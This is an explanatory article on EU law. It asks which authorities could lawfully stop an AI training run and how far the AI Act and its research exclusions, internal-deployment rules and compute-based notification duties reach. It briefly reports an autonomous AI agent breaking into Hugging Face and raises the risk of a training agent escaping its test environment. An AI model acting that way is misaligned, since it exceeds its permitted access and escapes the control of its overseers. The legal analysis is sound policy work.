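# Who could lawfully stop an AI training run in the European Union

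## What it takes to stop a training run, and who might do it in the EU

A training run is the computation in which a developer uses data to adjust an AI model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most duties under the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, begin when a company first supplies a model or system on the Union market. The European Commission, the Union's executive, says that research and development before that point fall outside the Act.

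A government worried about what a model might do before it is sold would therefore have to find another way to stop the training, or show that the Act covers more than it seems to. Several authorities in the EU might try to stop it, mostly under laws written for other purposes. They would be seeking a halt, meaning a binding order that makes a developer stop a training run. Keeping the finished model off the market doesn't count as a halt, and neither does a company's own decision to wait.

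### The stages of training

Developers of a large model first collect data and run small experiments to find out which design is worth the money. They then pre-train the model, starting with random weights and having it predict each next fragment of text. Software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of fragments, the model has its general knowledge and abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run so that a hardware fault does not force them to start over.

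Fine-tuning then continues the process on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a test, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both stages use data to adjust the weights, so both are training. They matter for safety because a model can gain much of its skill at long, independent tasks during these stages, after the big run is over. A developer can also train a model further months later, when customers are already using it.

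Training is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

How long that takes depends on the hardware:

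duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of processors × useful FLOP per second per processor)

A site with 100,000 processors would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second if each processor did 4 × 10^14, a round figure for recent chips. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, just under three days, and 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. These numbers are rough, since real runs lose time to faults and restarts. But an authority that needed a month to decide would be too late to stop the smaller run, while it could stop the larger one with about nine-tenths of the work still to do.

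### Why a halt differs from a product ban

A product ban applies where somebody supplies or uses the product. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images began to apply on 2 December 2026. Nobody may place such a system on the Union market, put it into service or use it there, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) explains. Placing on the market means the first commercial supply for distribution or use in the Union, and putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, including the provider's own. The list does not include training, but this matters little for an app that causes harm when someone uses it.

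It matters more for a very capable general model. The weights are files, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training run. Withdrawing the model from sale does not bring the copies back. Checkpoints saved during training are worth stealing well before the run ends.

Developers treat this as a real danger. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the two main reasons were the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation. According to UA.News, Anthropic also now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder.

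A ban on sales would not prevent internal deployment, the use of a model only inside the company that developed it. A laboratory can use a new model to write code and run experiments for the next one without releasing it to customers. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to build its successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to competitive pressure.

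There is still a decent case for waiting until the model is finished. A half-trained model has usually harmed nobody, its final abilities are hard to predict, and idle processors are expensive. A company could lose its place in the market because of a wrongful halt based on a guess. Checkpoints weaken that objection somewhat, since a developer who wins in court can resume training from the last saved copy, but it can't recover the lost weeks.

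Checkpoints also create a problem for the authority. An order to stop computing leaves the latest checkpoint intact, and the developer could copy it to a data centre outside the Union and continue training there. A lasting halt would need further terms on securing and moving the weights.

### Who might act

The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which the AI Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The office oversees these models' providers, the companies that develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the market under their own name.

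Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate these providers, order corrective measures and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Office is small. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. An AI Board of member states, a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum give advice but cannot give orders to companies.

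The Council, in which national ministers sit, and the European Parliament pass EU legislation. Neither normally addresses orders to a single AI developer, so to stop a training run they would normally have to pass a new law. This is slow, as the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The European Council, a separate body made up of the heads of state or government, sets political direction but does not legislate. Its members held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin and will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

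Member-state governments command police forces and armies, and most have some form of emergency power. The EU treaties also leave national security to these governments alone. National regulators, which rank below the governments, each apply a particular law. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists Germany's Federal Network Agency as the central authority for the AI Act and the financial supervisor BaFin as the authority overseeing AI in regulated financial services. Other authorities handle data protection and export licences.

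Courts mostly become involved when a company challenges an order. The Court of Justice of the European Union reviews the Commission's actions. National courts review national orders and can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. Individuals and organisations can also sue directly to enforce the December ban on intimate-image systems.

The powers of each of these bodies depend first on conferral, the rule in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union that the Union may act only within the powers the member states have given it in the treaties. All other powers stay with the states. Each EU law must therefore rest on a particular treaty article, called its legal basis, and the Court can annul a law that lacks one. The treaty also limits how the Union uses the powers it has, through proportionality, the rule that a measure may not go further than its aim requires.

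The AI Act is based mainly on the Union's power to make the internal market work. The European Commission justifies the Act on the ground that differing national responses could fragment that market. The Act's duties therefore centre on the supply of products, and it gives the Commission no general mandate to prevent dangerous research. The Commission would need a legal text that allowed it to act against even an alarming training run, and that text would need a basis in the treaties.

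A member state has no such problem with the source of its power, but it still needs a basis in its own law and may not contradict EU law. Where the EU has replaced differing national rules with a single one (harmonisation), that rule limits what a state can add.

### Five questions for every legal route

Whichever law an authority relies on, five questions decide whether it could produce a halt.

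1. Does the power cover training, or only the sale, export or use of what comes out?
2. Who holds it?
3. Can that body act before the run ends?
4. What follows if the developer refuses?
5. Would the order survive in court?

A route can do well on four of these and still be useless. For example, a power that plainly covers training is of little use if its procedure takes longer than the run. The authority also can't begin until it learns that the run exists, and a data centre full of processors looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

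A developer ordered to stop a training run might refuse. A fine makes continuing more expensive, but a company that expects a large enough gain may pay it and carry on. Police who enter the building, or a data-centre operator ordered to cut off the processors, can stop the run without the developer's cooperation. The operator is often a separate company with its own contracts, so it matters which companies the law allows an authority to give orders to.

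A judge would ask whether the authority had the power to act and followed the procedure, whether its evidence supported the decision, and whether a milder measure would have been enough. Challenging a Commission decision does not suspend it; the company has to ask the Court for suspension. If a run lasts only a few weeks, the ruling on suspension may settle the matter in practice, because any final judgment would come much later.

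### Four training runs

The answers change with who is training, where, and for whom. Four invented cases cover the main combinations.

In Run 1, a company established in the EU pre-trains a new model in an EU data centre, and no part of the model is on sale yet. The people, the machines and the weights are all in the EU. The difficulty is that the duties that come with a sale may not have begun yet.

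In Run 2, the same company continues training a model it already sells in the Union. It therefore already has obligations as a provider, and the AI Office can open a file on it. It is much less clear whether those obligations allow anyone to interrupt the new training or only to act against the version on sale.

In Run 3, a foreign company trains a model in an EU data centre and will use or release it only outside the Union. European police can reach the processors, but no European customer will receive the model, so a law that depends on the Union market has little basis to apply.

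In Run 4, a developer trains a model for a member state's defence ministry. The Act exempts AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever kind of organisation does the work. The member state's government, which is the customer, has the clearest power to stop the run.

### How much frontier training takes place in the EU

Public information suggests that little frontier training takes place in the EU, though the evidence is indirect. In the November 2026 passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei described a race among American companies a few months apart, with Chinese models rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind them, and mentioned no European developer. Mistral AI, of France, is the only European company among the signatories that Soares names for the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Mistral is the natural candidate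 for Run 1 and Run 2, but it can rent processors abroad, so its nationality does not determine where a given run takes place.

The Commission's ambitions have shifted too. In September 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called European AI essential to the continent's future independence. A year later, she said that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it itself (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*).

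The computing capacity may be built anyway. The Brussels Times reported that the EU is planning seven "AI gigafactories" and mobilising around €30 billion for them. Tech Policy Press' *State of the Union 2025* (2025) reported that each is intended to have more than 100,000 advanced processors, the figure used in the calculation above, and counted 76 expressions of interest across 16 member states. A strategy paper by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, proposes raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței*. The present share is presumably well below that, and only some of it is used for training.

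A lawful halt in the EU would affect few of the training runs that cause alarm today, because most of them take place in the United States, where the EU's leverage lies in access to its market. If the gigafactories open and rent space to foreign developers, runs like Run 3 will become more common.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. Soares called it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began days later, on 2 August, and the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

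On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, explains that he meant companies should take enough time to make models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should stop. Constantin adds that much of what Amodei asked for has been binding in the EU since August 2025 for models with systemic risk.

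Four days later, in *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) told the European Parliament in Strasbourg that she wanted a Europe "that has the power to act". On AI she took up Amodei's phrase. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her as saying that developers were "ringing the alarm" after the Hugging Face incident and that chief executives wanted "to pace the frontier". Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) presented this as support for a pause, which goes further than what she said. She promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support the industry's own efforts, but she announced no power to order anyone to stop. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) noted that she offered only partnerships and a meeting with no date.

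Anthropic's delay, which Amodei disclosed on 30 November, is the closest example here to a stopped training run, but the company postponed a start rather than interrupting a run in progress. UA.News reported that smaller-scale research continued. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the delay would last until at least January. Only Anthropic can decide whether to extend or end it, and its rivals can continue training in the meantime.

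Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. European procedure has moved more slowly. In late November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same issue describes an open letter to EU leaders, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, which urged the Commission to follow up those questions with every measure at its disposal. The strongest measures the letter named were fines and removal from the market.

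## Whether the AI Act covers a model still in training

The Commission can fine a company or pull its model from the market only where the AI Act applies. Whether the Act applies to a training run depends on a few short provisions in Articles 2 and 3, which are hard to read separately because most of them use terms that another provision defines.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, added the ban on intimate-image systems, and changed Article 2's provisions on regulated products and personal data. But the amended EU AI Act's *Article 2* keeps the 2024 wording in the three paragraphs that matter most for training: paragraph 1 on who falls under the Act, and paragraphs 6 and 8 on research.

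### Who falls under the Act

Article 2(1) lists the people and companies to which the Act applies. Three entries could matter to an AI developer:

- providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market, or put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever the provider has its seat;
- deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, if they have an establishment or are located in the Union;
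- providers and deployers in other countries, if somebody uses the system's output in the Union.

The other entries, such as importers and distributors, concern the later life of a product. None of them depends on where the processors are.

Article 2(1) treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained network, essentially its weights and design. A system is a model combined with other components that let somebody use it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) explains that adding a user interface is enough to turn a model into a system. A company can bring a system under the Act by placing it on the market or putting it into service, but for a general-purpose model, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market.

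Article 3 defines both placing on the market and putting into service in terms of supply. A company places a system or model on the market only when it first makes it available on the Union market (Article 3(9)), and it must do so as part of a commercial activity, though the supply can be free (Article 3(10)). Putting into service includes the provider's own use only if that use is in the Union and serves the purpose the provider intended (Article 3(11)). During pre-training, the developer hasn't supplied the model to anyone, and there is usually nothing yet that a customer or an employee could use.

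The definition of a provider in Article 3(3) leads to the same result, because it requires placing on the market or putting into service as well as development. A company that has only developed a model is not yet its provider, although it may be the provider of older models.

Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, excludes "AI models that are used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A model in pre-training therefore isn't a general-purpose AI model under the Act until its release, however much computation has gone into it.

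The exception for models "used for research" is ambiguous. The phrase can mean that people are experimenting on the model, or that the model is doing the research itself, for example by writing the training code for its successor. The difference matters a great deal to a laboratory that uses its own models to write code. Wernick and Meding ask when a general-purpose model counts as being used for research and find the exception vague.

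### The two research exclusions

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" from the Act until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. The activity must still comply with other EU law, so data-protection or export rules can apply to a training run that the AI Act does not cover. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions.

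That limit probably doesn't reach reinforcement learning in which an agent works on live websites. Wernick and Meding describe real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and they link the Act's conditions for such testing to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. A general-purpose agent that operates outside its training environment does not obviously fit that account. Ordinary pre-training involves no such testing.

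There is some disagreement about how much of a model's development Article 2(8) exempts. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the work into planning and experiments, pre-training, and post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). He leaves open whether the exemption covers all of these or only some. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memo, also leaves this open. An earlier version placed both pre-training and post-training outside the Act without qualification. That version seems closer to the text, at least on pre-training, because it's hard to see what "development activity" could mean if it left out the step in which the developer makes the model.

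Article 2(6) excludes systems and models, along with their output, if their makers developed them specifically for scientific research and development and put them into service for nothing else. This exclusion can continue once the model is in use, whereas the Article 2(8) exclusion ends at that point.

Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives the reasons for both. It separates scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt from the Act only until the product is on the market or in service. It adds that any other AI system researchers use remains subject to the Act. If a physics department uses a commercial chatbot, for example, the chatbot's maker still has its duties.

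Wernick and Meding point out that the research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions putting into service but not placing on the market, so a scientist who uploads a model to Hugging Face may lose the exemption. Even a free download can count as placing on the market. A company that published checkpoints from an unfinished training run could make the Act apply in the same way.

Wernick and Meding also argue that the exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) don't protect work on prohibited systems, such as those for social scoring, because Article 5 bans using these systems as well as supplying them. This is doubtful, since none of the Regulation, including Article 5, applies to what those exclusions cover. Even if Wernick and Meding are right, a ban on use doesn't forbid training.

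### How the exclusions entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no general exclusion for research. Wernick and Meding note that critics faulted the early drafts for this, and that nobody had reviewed the Act's likely effect on academic research.

The legislators added the AI Act's research exclusions in stages. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 excluded systems made solely for scientific research. It also excluded all research and development activity on AI systems, with no cut-off point. Parliament's position of June 2023 excluded research, testing and development only until a system was marketed or first used, and it kept real-world testing under the Act. In the 2024 text, Article 2(6) follows the Council's exclusion for scientific research, and Article 2(8) follows Parliament's time-limited exclusion.

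The 2021 proposal also had no rules for general-purpose models. When the legislators added some, they put a further research exclusion in the definition in Article 3(63) instead of relying on Article 2. The two exclusions overlap for a model in development. Wernick and Meding think it is uncertain whether Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply to general-purpose models at all. They think such models have their own exceptions. A model in pre-training is excluded either way.

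The legislators could have adopted an open-ended exclusion for development but chose one that expires. A court might conclude from this that they meant commercial developers to be free only until the product appeared. That conclusion would help an authority once a model is on sale, but not one that wants to step in earlier.

### Whether Article 2(8) excludes anything

If the Act's duties begin with the first sale or use, an exclusion for everything before that moment has no effect. The legal scholar Michèle Finck raises this objection in her editorial *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025), noting that Article 2(8) may exempt only what the Act never covered. Pistillo sees the same overlap but doesn't consider it a problem. He thinks it shows that the provisions are consistent, because the exclusion ends where the Act's scope begins.

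The overlap makes it harder to use the Act to stop a run. Even if a court read "development activity" so narrowly that the exclusion in Article 2(8) did not cover large-scale pre-training, the Commission would still have to find pre-training in Article 2(1), which does not include it. Deleting Article 2(8) would not be enough, because Parliament and the Council would still have to add training to the events that make the Act apply.

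Developers might also use Finck's point. Courts tend to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, so a company could argue that Article 2(8) must exempt something the Act would otherwise cover. The obvious candidate is work on the next version of a model already on sale, as in Run 2.

### When a company uses its own model

Companies often use a model before they release it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. He worries most about models that help build their successors. The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment, but California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

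Pistillo finds four phrases in Article 2(1) that might nevertheless cover it. The most direct is the reference to providers that put AI systems into service, because the definition of putting into service includes supply for the provider's "own use in the Union". A laboratory that gives its engineers in Paris an unreleased coding assistant has supplied a system for its own use and for its intended purpose, which is to help those engineers. Wernick and Meding also read putting into service as including systems that an organisation develops for in-house use. This reading is hard to dispute for AI systems.

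Pistillo's argument from placing on the market is less convincing. Making a system available requires a commercial activity, which need not be a sale. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. On that basis, a company could place a system on the market by handing it to its own staff. Pistillo himself doubts this reading, which strains the natural meaning of the words and would leave very little difference between marketing a system and putting it into service.

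The remaining two arguments concern companies that develop their systems abroad. A company that uses an AI system under its own authority is a deployer, whether it bought the system or built it. The Act could therefore apply if a foreign laboratory's staff in the EU used an assistant that their colleagues built overseas. On output, Pistillo thinks the Act could apply even to a research system that the laboratory ran only in California, if it sent the results to a team in Europe that worked with them.

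All four arguments are about systems, so the Commission would gain little from winning any of them unless the model also came under the Act. The heavy duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, and using an assistant to write training code isn't obviously one of them. The duties for very capable AI fall on the providers of general-purpose models.

### Recital 97 and the unreleased model

A company with an unreleased model could argue that it may use the model internally for as long as it likes without coming under the AI Act's rules for models. Article 2(1) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models still in research and development, and under recital 97 providers' obligations begin when the model is placed on the market.

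Pistillo replies with another sentence of recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and then markets that system or puts it into service. Laboratories rarely work with bare weights. A model needs an interface, tools and permissions before it can do much, and with those it is part of a system. Once the engineers start to use that system, the model counts as placed on the market and the rules for models apply. He adds that the company's reading would have an odd result, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not the most capable models.

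The reply depends heavily on a recital, and recitals aren't legally binding. Pistillo cites a Court of Justice judgment holding that a recital may help to interpret a rule. He also cites a line of cases holding that a recital can't override an article, and uses it to reject a generous reading of recital 109 on scientific research. A developer could cite those same cases to argue that Article 2(1) mentions putting into service for systems but not for models, and that a recital can't supply the missing words. The Commission would answer that recital 97 merely explains what making a model available means. The Court could reasonably accept either argument.

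Under Recital 97, the obligations for models also should not apply where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A tool that sorts a laboratory's own paperwork would qualify. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model is a harder case, because the company would have to argue that this work isn't essential to its products. According to Pistillo, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. So the Commission evidently doesn't regard all internal use as exempt.

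The recital seems to withdraw the exception for the most capable models, because it adds that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, given how much harm they could do. But recital 97 also repeats that the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are marketed. Wernick and Meding read this as a research exception that also covers systemic-risk models, though they wonder how prototyping could ever be the sole purpose of such a model. If they are right, "always" applies only once a general-purpose AI model exists in the legal sense, and the dispute again depends on whether internal use amounts to marketing.

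A laboratory that uses an unreleased systemic-risk model for its daily work should probably expect the Commission to treat the Act as applicable, but it is much less certain that the Court would agree.

### The comparison with chemicals law

The laboratory could also invoke Article 2(6) and claim that its internal model is solely for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which also places lighter requirements on scientific research than on product development.

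REACH defines scientific research as experiments or analysis under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency gives laboratory-scale experiments as an example. Product-oriented research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The agency's examples include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant.

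Pistillo derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. He would count it as science when researchers train a model with a deliberately planted flaw to see whether safety training removes it, or train a model to study how its internal computations work. He would also count a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. A reinforcement-learning method that fixes weaknesses in current systems would be product-oriented, as would a way to get more work out of each processor.

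The test of scale fails for very large projects, as he acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is far larger than a chemist's laboratory, yet nobody would call it product development. About 3,000 authors belonged to the collaboration that announced the Higgs boson there. Pistillo credits Finck with comparing the AI Act to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which doesn't mention scale when it describes scientific research. Recital 159 of the GDPR calls for a broad reading of the term that includes technological development and privately funded research. If that reading carried over to the AI Act, a company could describe a good deal of frontier training as scientific research.

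Purpose is not a reliable test either, because a new learning method that comes out of a pure experiment may end up in the next commercial model. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research*, describe research and commercialisation as a spectrum. They ask whether a model developed only for research loses its exemption retroactively once somebody sees commercial value in it. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether anyone must then check the trained model for compliance back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website for public administrations, stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice.

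A commercial laboratory is unlikely to qualify for this exemption, because scientific research must be the model's "sole purpose" and the laboratory trains models to sell them or to build others it can sell. A public institute that trained an enormous model purely to study it would have a much stronger claim. If it qualified, the Act would not apply to the model during training or afterwards, as long as the institute used it only for science and didn't publish it.

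### Runs 1, 2 and 3

Even if the Court decided every doubtful point in Pistillo's favour, the Act would start to apply only when somebody first used the system, which happens after pre-training. His reading would extend the Act to the period between the end of training and public release, but not to a run that has produced nothing usable.

That is the position in Run 1. The EU company has supplied nothing, isn't yet the provider of the new model, and is doing development work that Article 2(8) excludes from the Act. Its plan to sell the model next year doesn't change this, because the Act's duties begin with the sale.

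Whether the Act applies is less clear if the company starts to use checkpoints from an unfinished run. Suppose the run is planned to reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. After 100 days it has used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 35 times the systemic-risk threshold. The company copies the latest checkpoint, fine-tunes the copy for a few days and gives it to its programmers as a coding assistant while the main run continues.

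If the company only measured what the checkpoint could do, this would be testing, and Article 2(8) would still apply. Daily use by programmers is different because it involves a real environment and real data, which is where Bizzaro and Napolitano say testing ends. The assistant is then a system in service, and under Pistillo's argument the model inside it counts as marketed.

The Act may still not cover the main run. The company would argue that the marketed model is the copy it took on day 100, and that the weights still in training belong to a different, unreleased model. The Commission could answer that both are part of one model lifecycle, which under its guidelines begins with the large pre-training run and includes the provider's later development. If the Commission is right, the exclusion in Article 2(8) has expired for the main run too, because the model has already been put to use.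 The company could prevent this by keeping its programmers on an older model until the run ends, or by giving the assistant only to staff outside the Union and keeping the results there too.

The Commission is in a better position with Run 2, because the company has already placed the model on the Union market and is its provider. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act only work done before a model is placed on the market, so, read literally, it no longer covers further training of the same model. The company will reply that it is building a new version, and that the exclusion is meant to cover development before that version is released.

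The outcome depends on whether the new training produces a new model or continues the old one. A company that discards the weights and restarts from random ones is clearly making a new model, so its position under the Act is the same as in Run 1. A company that spends another two weeks fine-tuning the model it has on sale has a much weaker case for calling the result a new model. A lot of ordinary practice, such as months of reinforcement learning on an existing base model, falls between these two cases, and the wording of Article 2(8) doesn't settle whether it produces a new model.

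The Act doesn't cover Run 3, even though the whole run takes place in the Union, because the foreign company places nothing on the Union market and nobody in the Union uses the system or its output. The Act wouldn't cover the finished model either. An EU company that trained a model in the Union and sold it only in Japan would be in nearly the same position, but would find it harder to avoid using the model in its own offices.

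In Run 3, the foreign company might leave the trained model in the European data centre and let its engineers abroad use it from there. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" in the definition of putting into service is still unclear, so the Act might apply even though the users are outside the Union. If it did, it would apply only from the first use, after the training run had ended.

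The Act's territorial scope can therefore seem backwards to anyone worried about training. The Act may apply to a system that a laboratory trains and runs in California if a few employees in Dublin use its output, but it doesn't apply to a larger model that the same laboratory trains in a European data centre and sends back to California, as long as the Dublin office never uses it or its output.

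## Safety duties that reach back into training

A company that intends to sell a very capable model in the Union has duties under the AI Act long before the sale. It must tell the Commission about the model, assess its risks and protect its weights from theft, and it can't do all of this properly if it waits until training is over. The Commission believes these duties apply during the training run, but some lawyers argue that the duties can't apply yet, because the Act doesn't cover the model at that stage.

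The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain much of the detail. The Commission approved their content on 18 July 2025 as C(2025) 5045. The final version reportedly followed on 19 November as C(2025) 7719, so a lawyer who relied on the July text would need to check it against the later one. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who ignores them should expect a dispute.

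### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents and self-improving AI, according to the Commission's *ai scientific panel* page.

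Capabilities are hard to measure before a model is finished, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP of computation. Recital 111 counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data together, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

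The presumption can apply to a model that is still quite weak. A run planned for 10^27 FLOP passes 10^25 after 1% of its computation, when the model may be far behind products already on sale. The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises as the most advanced models improve, so a provider may argue that its model is over the compute threshold but no longer among the most advanced.

The provider has to supply the evidence for that argument, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. In its guidelines, the Commission says it will consider this evidence along with how far the total exceeds the threshold. It won't accept planned safeguards as a reason, since a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

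### Two weeks to notify the Commission

Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition matters during training because, according to Recital 112, developers reserve processors well ahead of a large run and can therefore know before the run ends that the model will meet the threshold.

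In its guidelines, the Commission goes further and expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should track actual and expected use, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold.

The annex to the guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of processors by their peak speed, the running time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. For example, 10,000 processors with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 100,000 of the same processors, it takes about three days.

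If the company settles its computing budget on the day the run starts and takes the full two weeks allowed, it gives notice on day 14.

| Processors | Planned total | Length of run | Progress on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | just over 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 48% |
| 100,000 | just over 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | finished 11 days earlier |
| 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 290 days | 5% |

In practice, a company usually settles its budget earlier than that. If it settled the budget six weeks before the start, the notice would be due four weeks before the start, whatever the size of the cluster. The worst case for the authority is a company that expected to stay below the threshold and learns otherwise only on crossing it. With 100,000 processors, that company could reach 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP before the two-week notice period ended.

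A company that wanted to delay could claim that its plan was provisional until the board approved it. The Commission has tried to prevent this by asking what the provider can reasonably foresee, so an unsigned budget would be a weak excuse if the company had already ordered the processors.

Early notification at least lets the Commission know that a run exists, but the notice contains little detail. Under the guidelines, it should give the estimated computation to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider that used the hardware method would probably disclose the number of processors and the length of the run, from which the Commission could work out how much time it had to act. The other method multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of training data and by a constant, usually six. A notice based on this method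 would not show when or where the run takes place.

The notice is also not an application for a permit, so the provider doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the Commission has no deadline by which to approve or refuse. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and impose a fine, but only after finding out about the model some other way.

### Assessing risk from the start of pre-training

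Article 55(1) contains the substantive safety duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, marketing or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

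Two of these duties, risk mitigation and cybersecurity, matter especially during a training run. The risk mitigation duty expressly covers risks that stem from development, such as an agent in reinforcement learning that breaks out of its test environment. The cybersecurity duty would protect checkpoints as well as the finished weights. Recitals 114 and 115 describe both duties as applying throughout the model's lifecycle.

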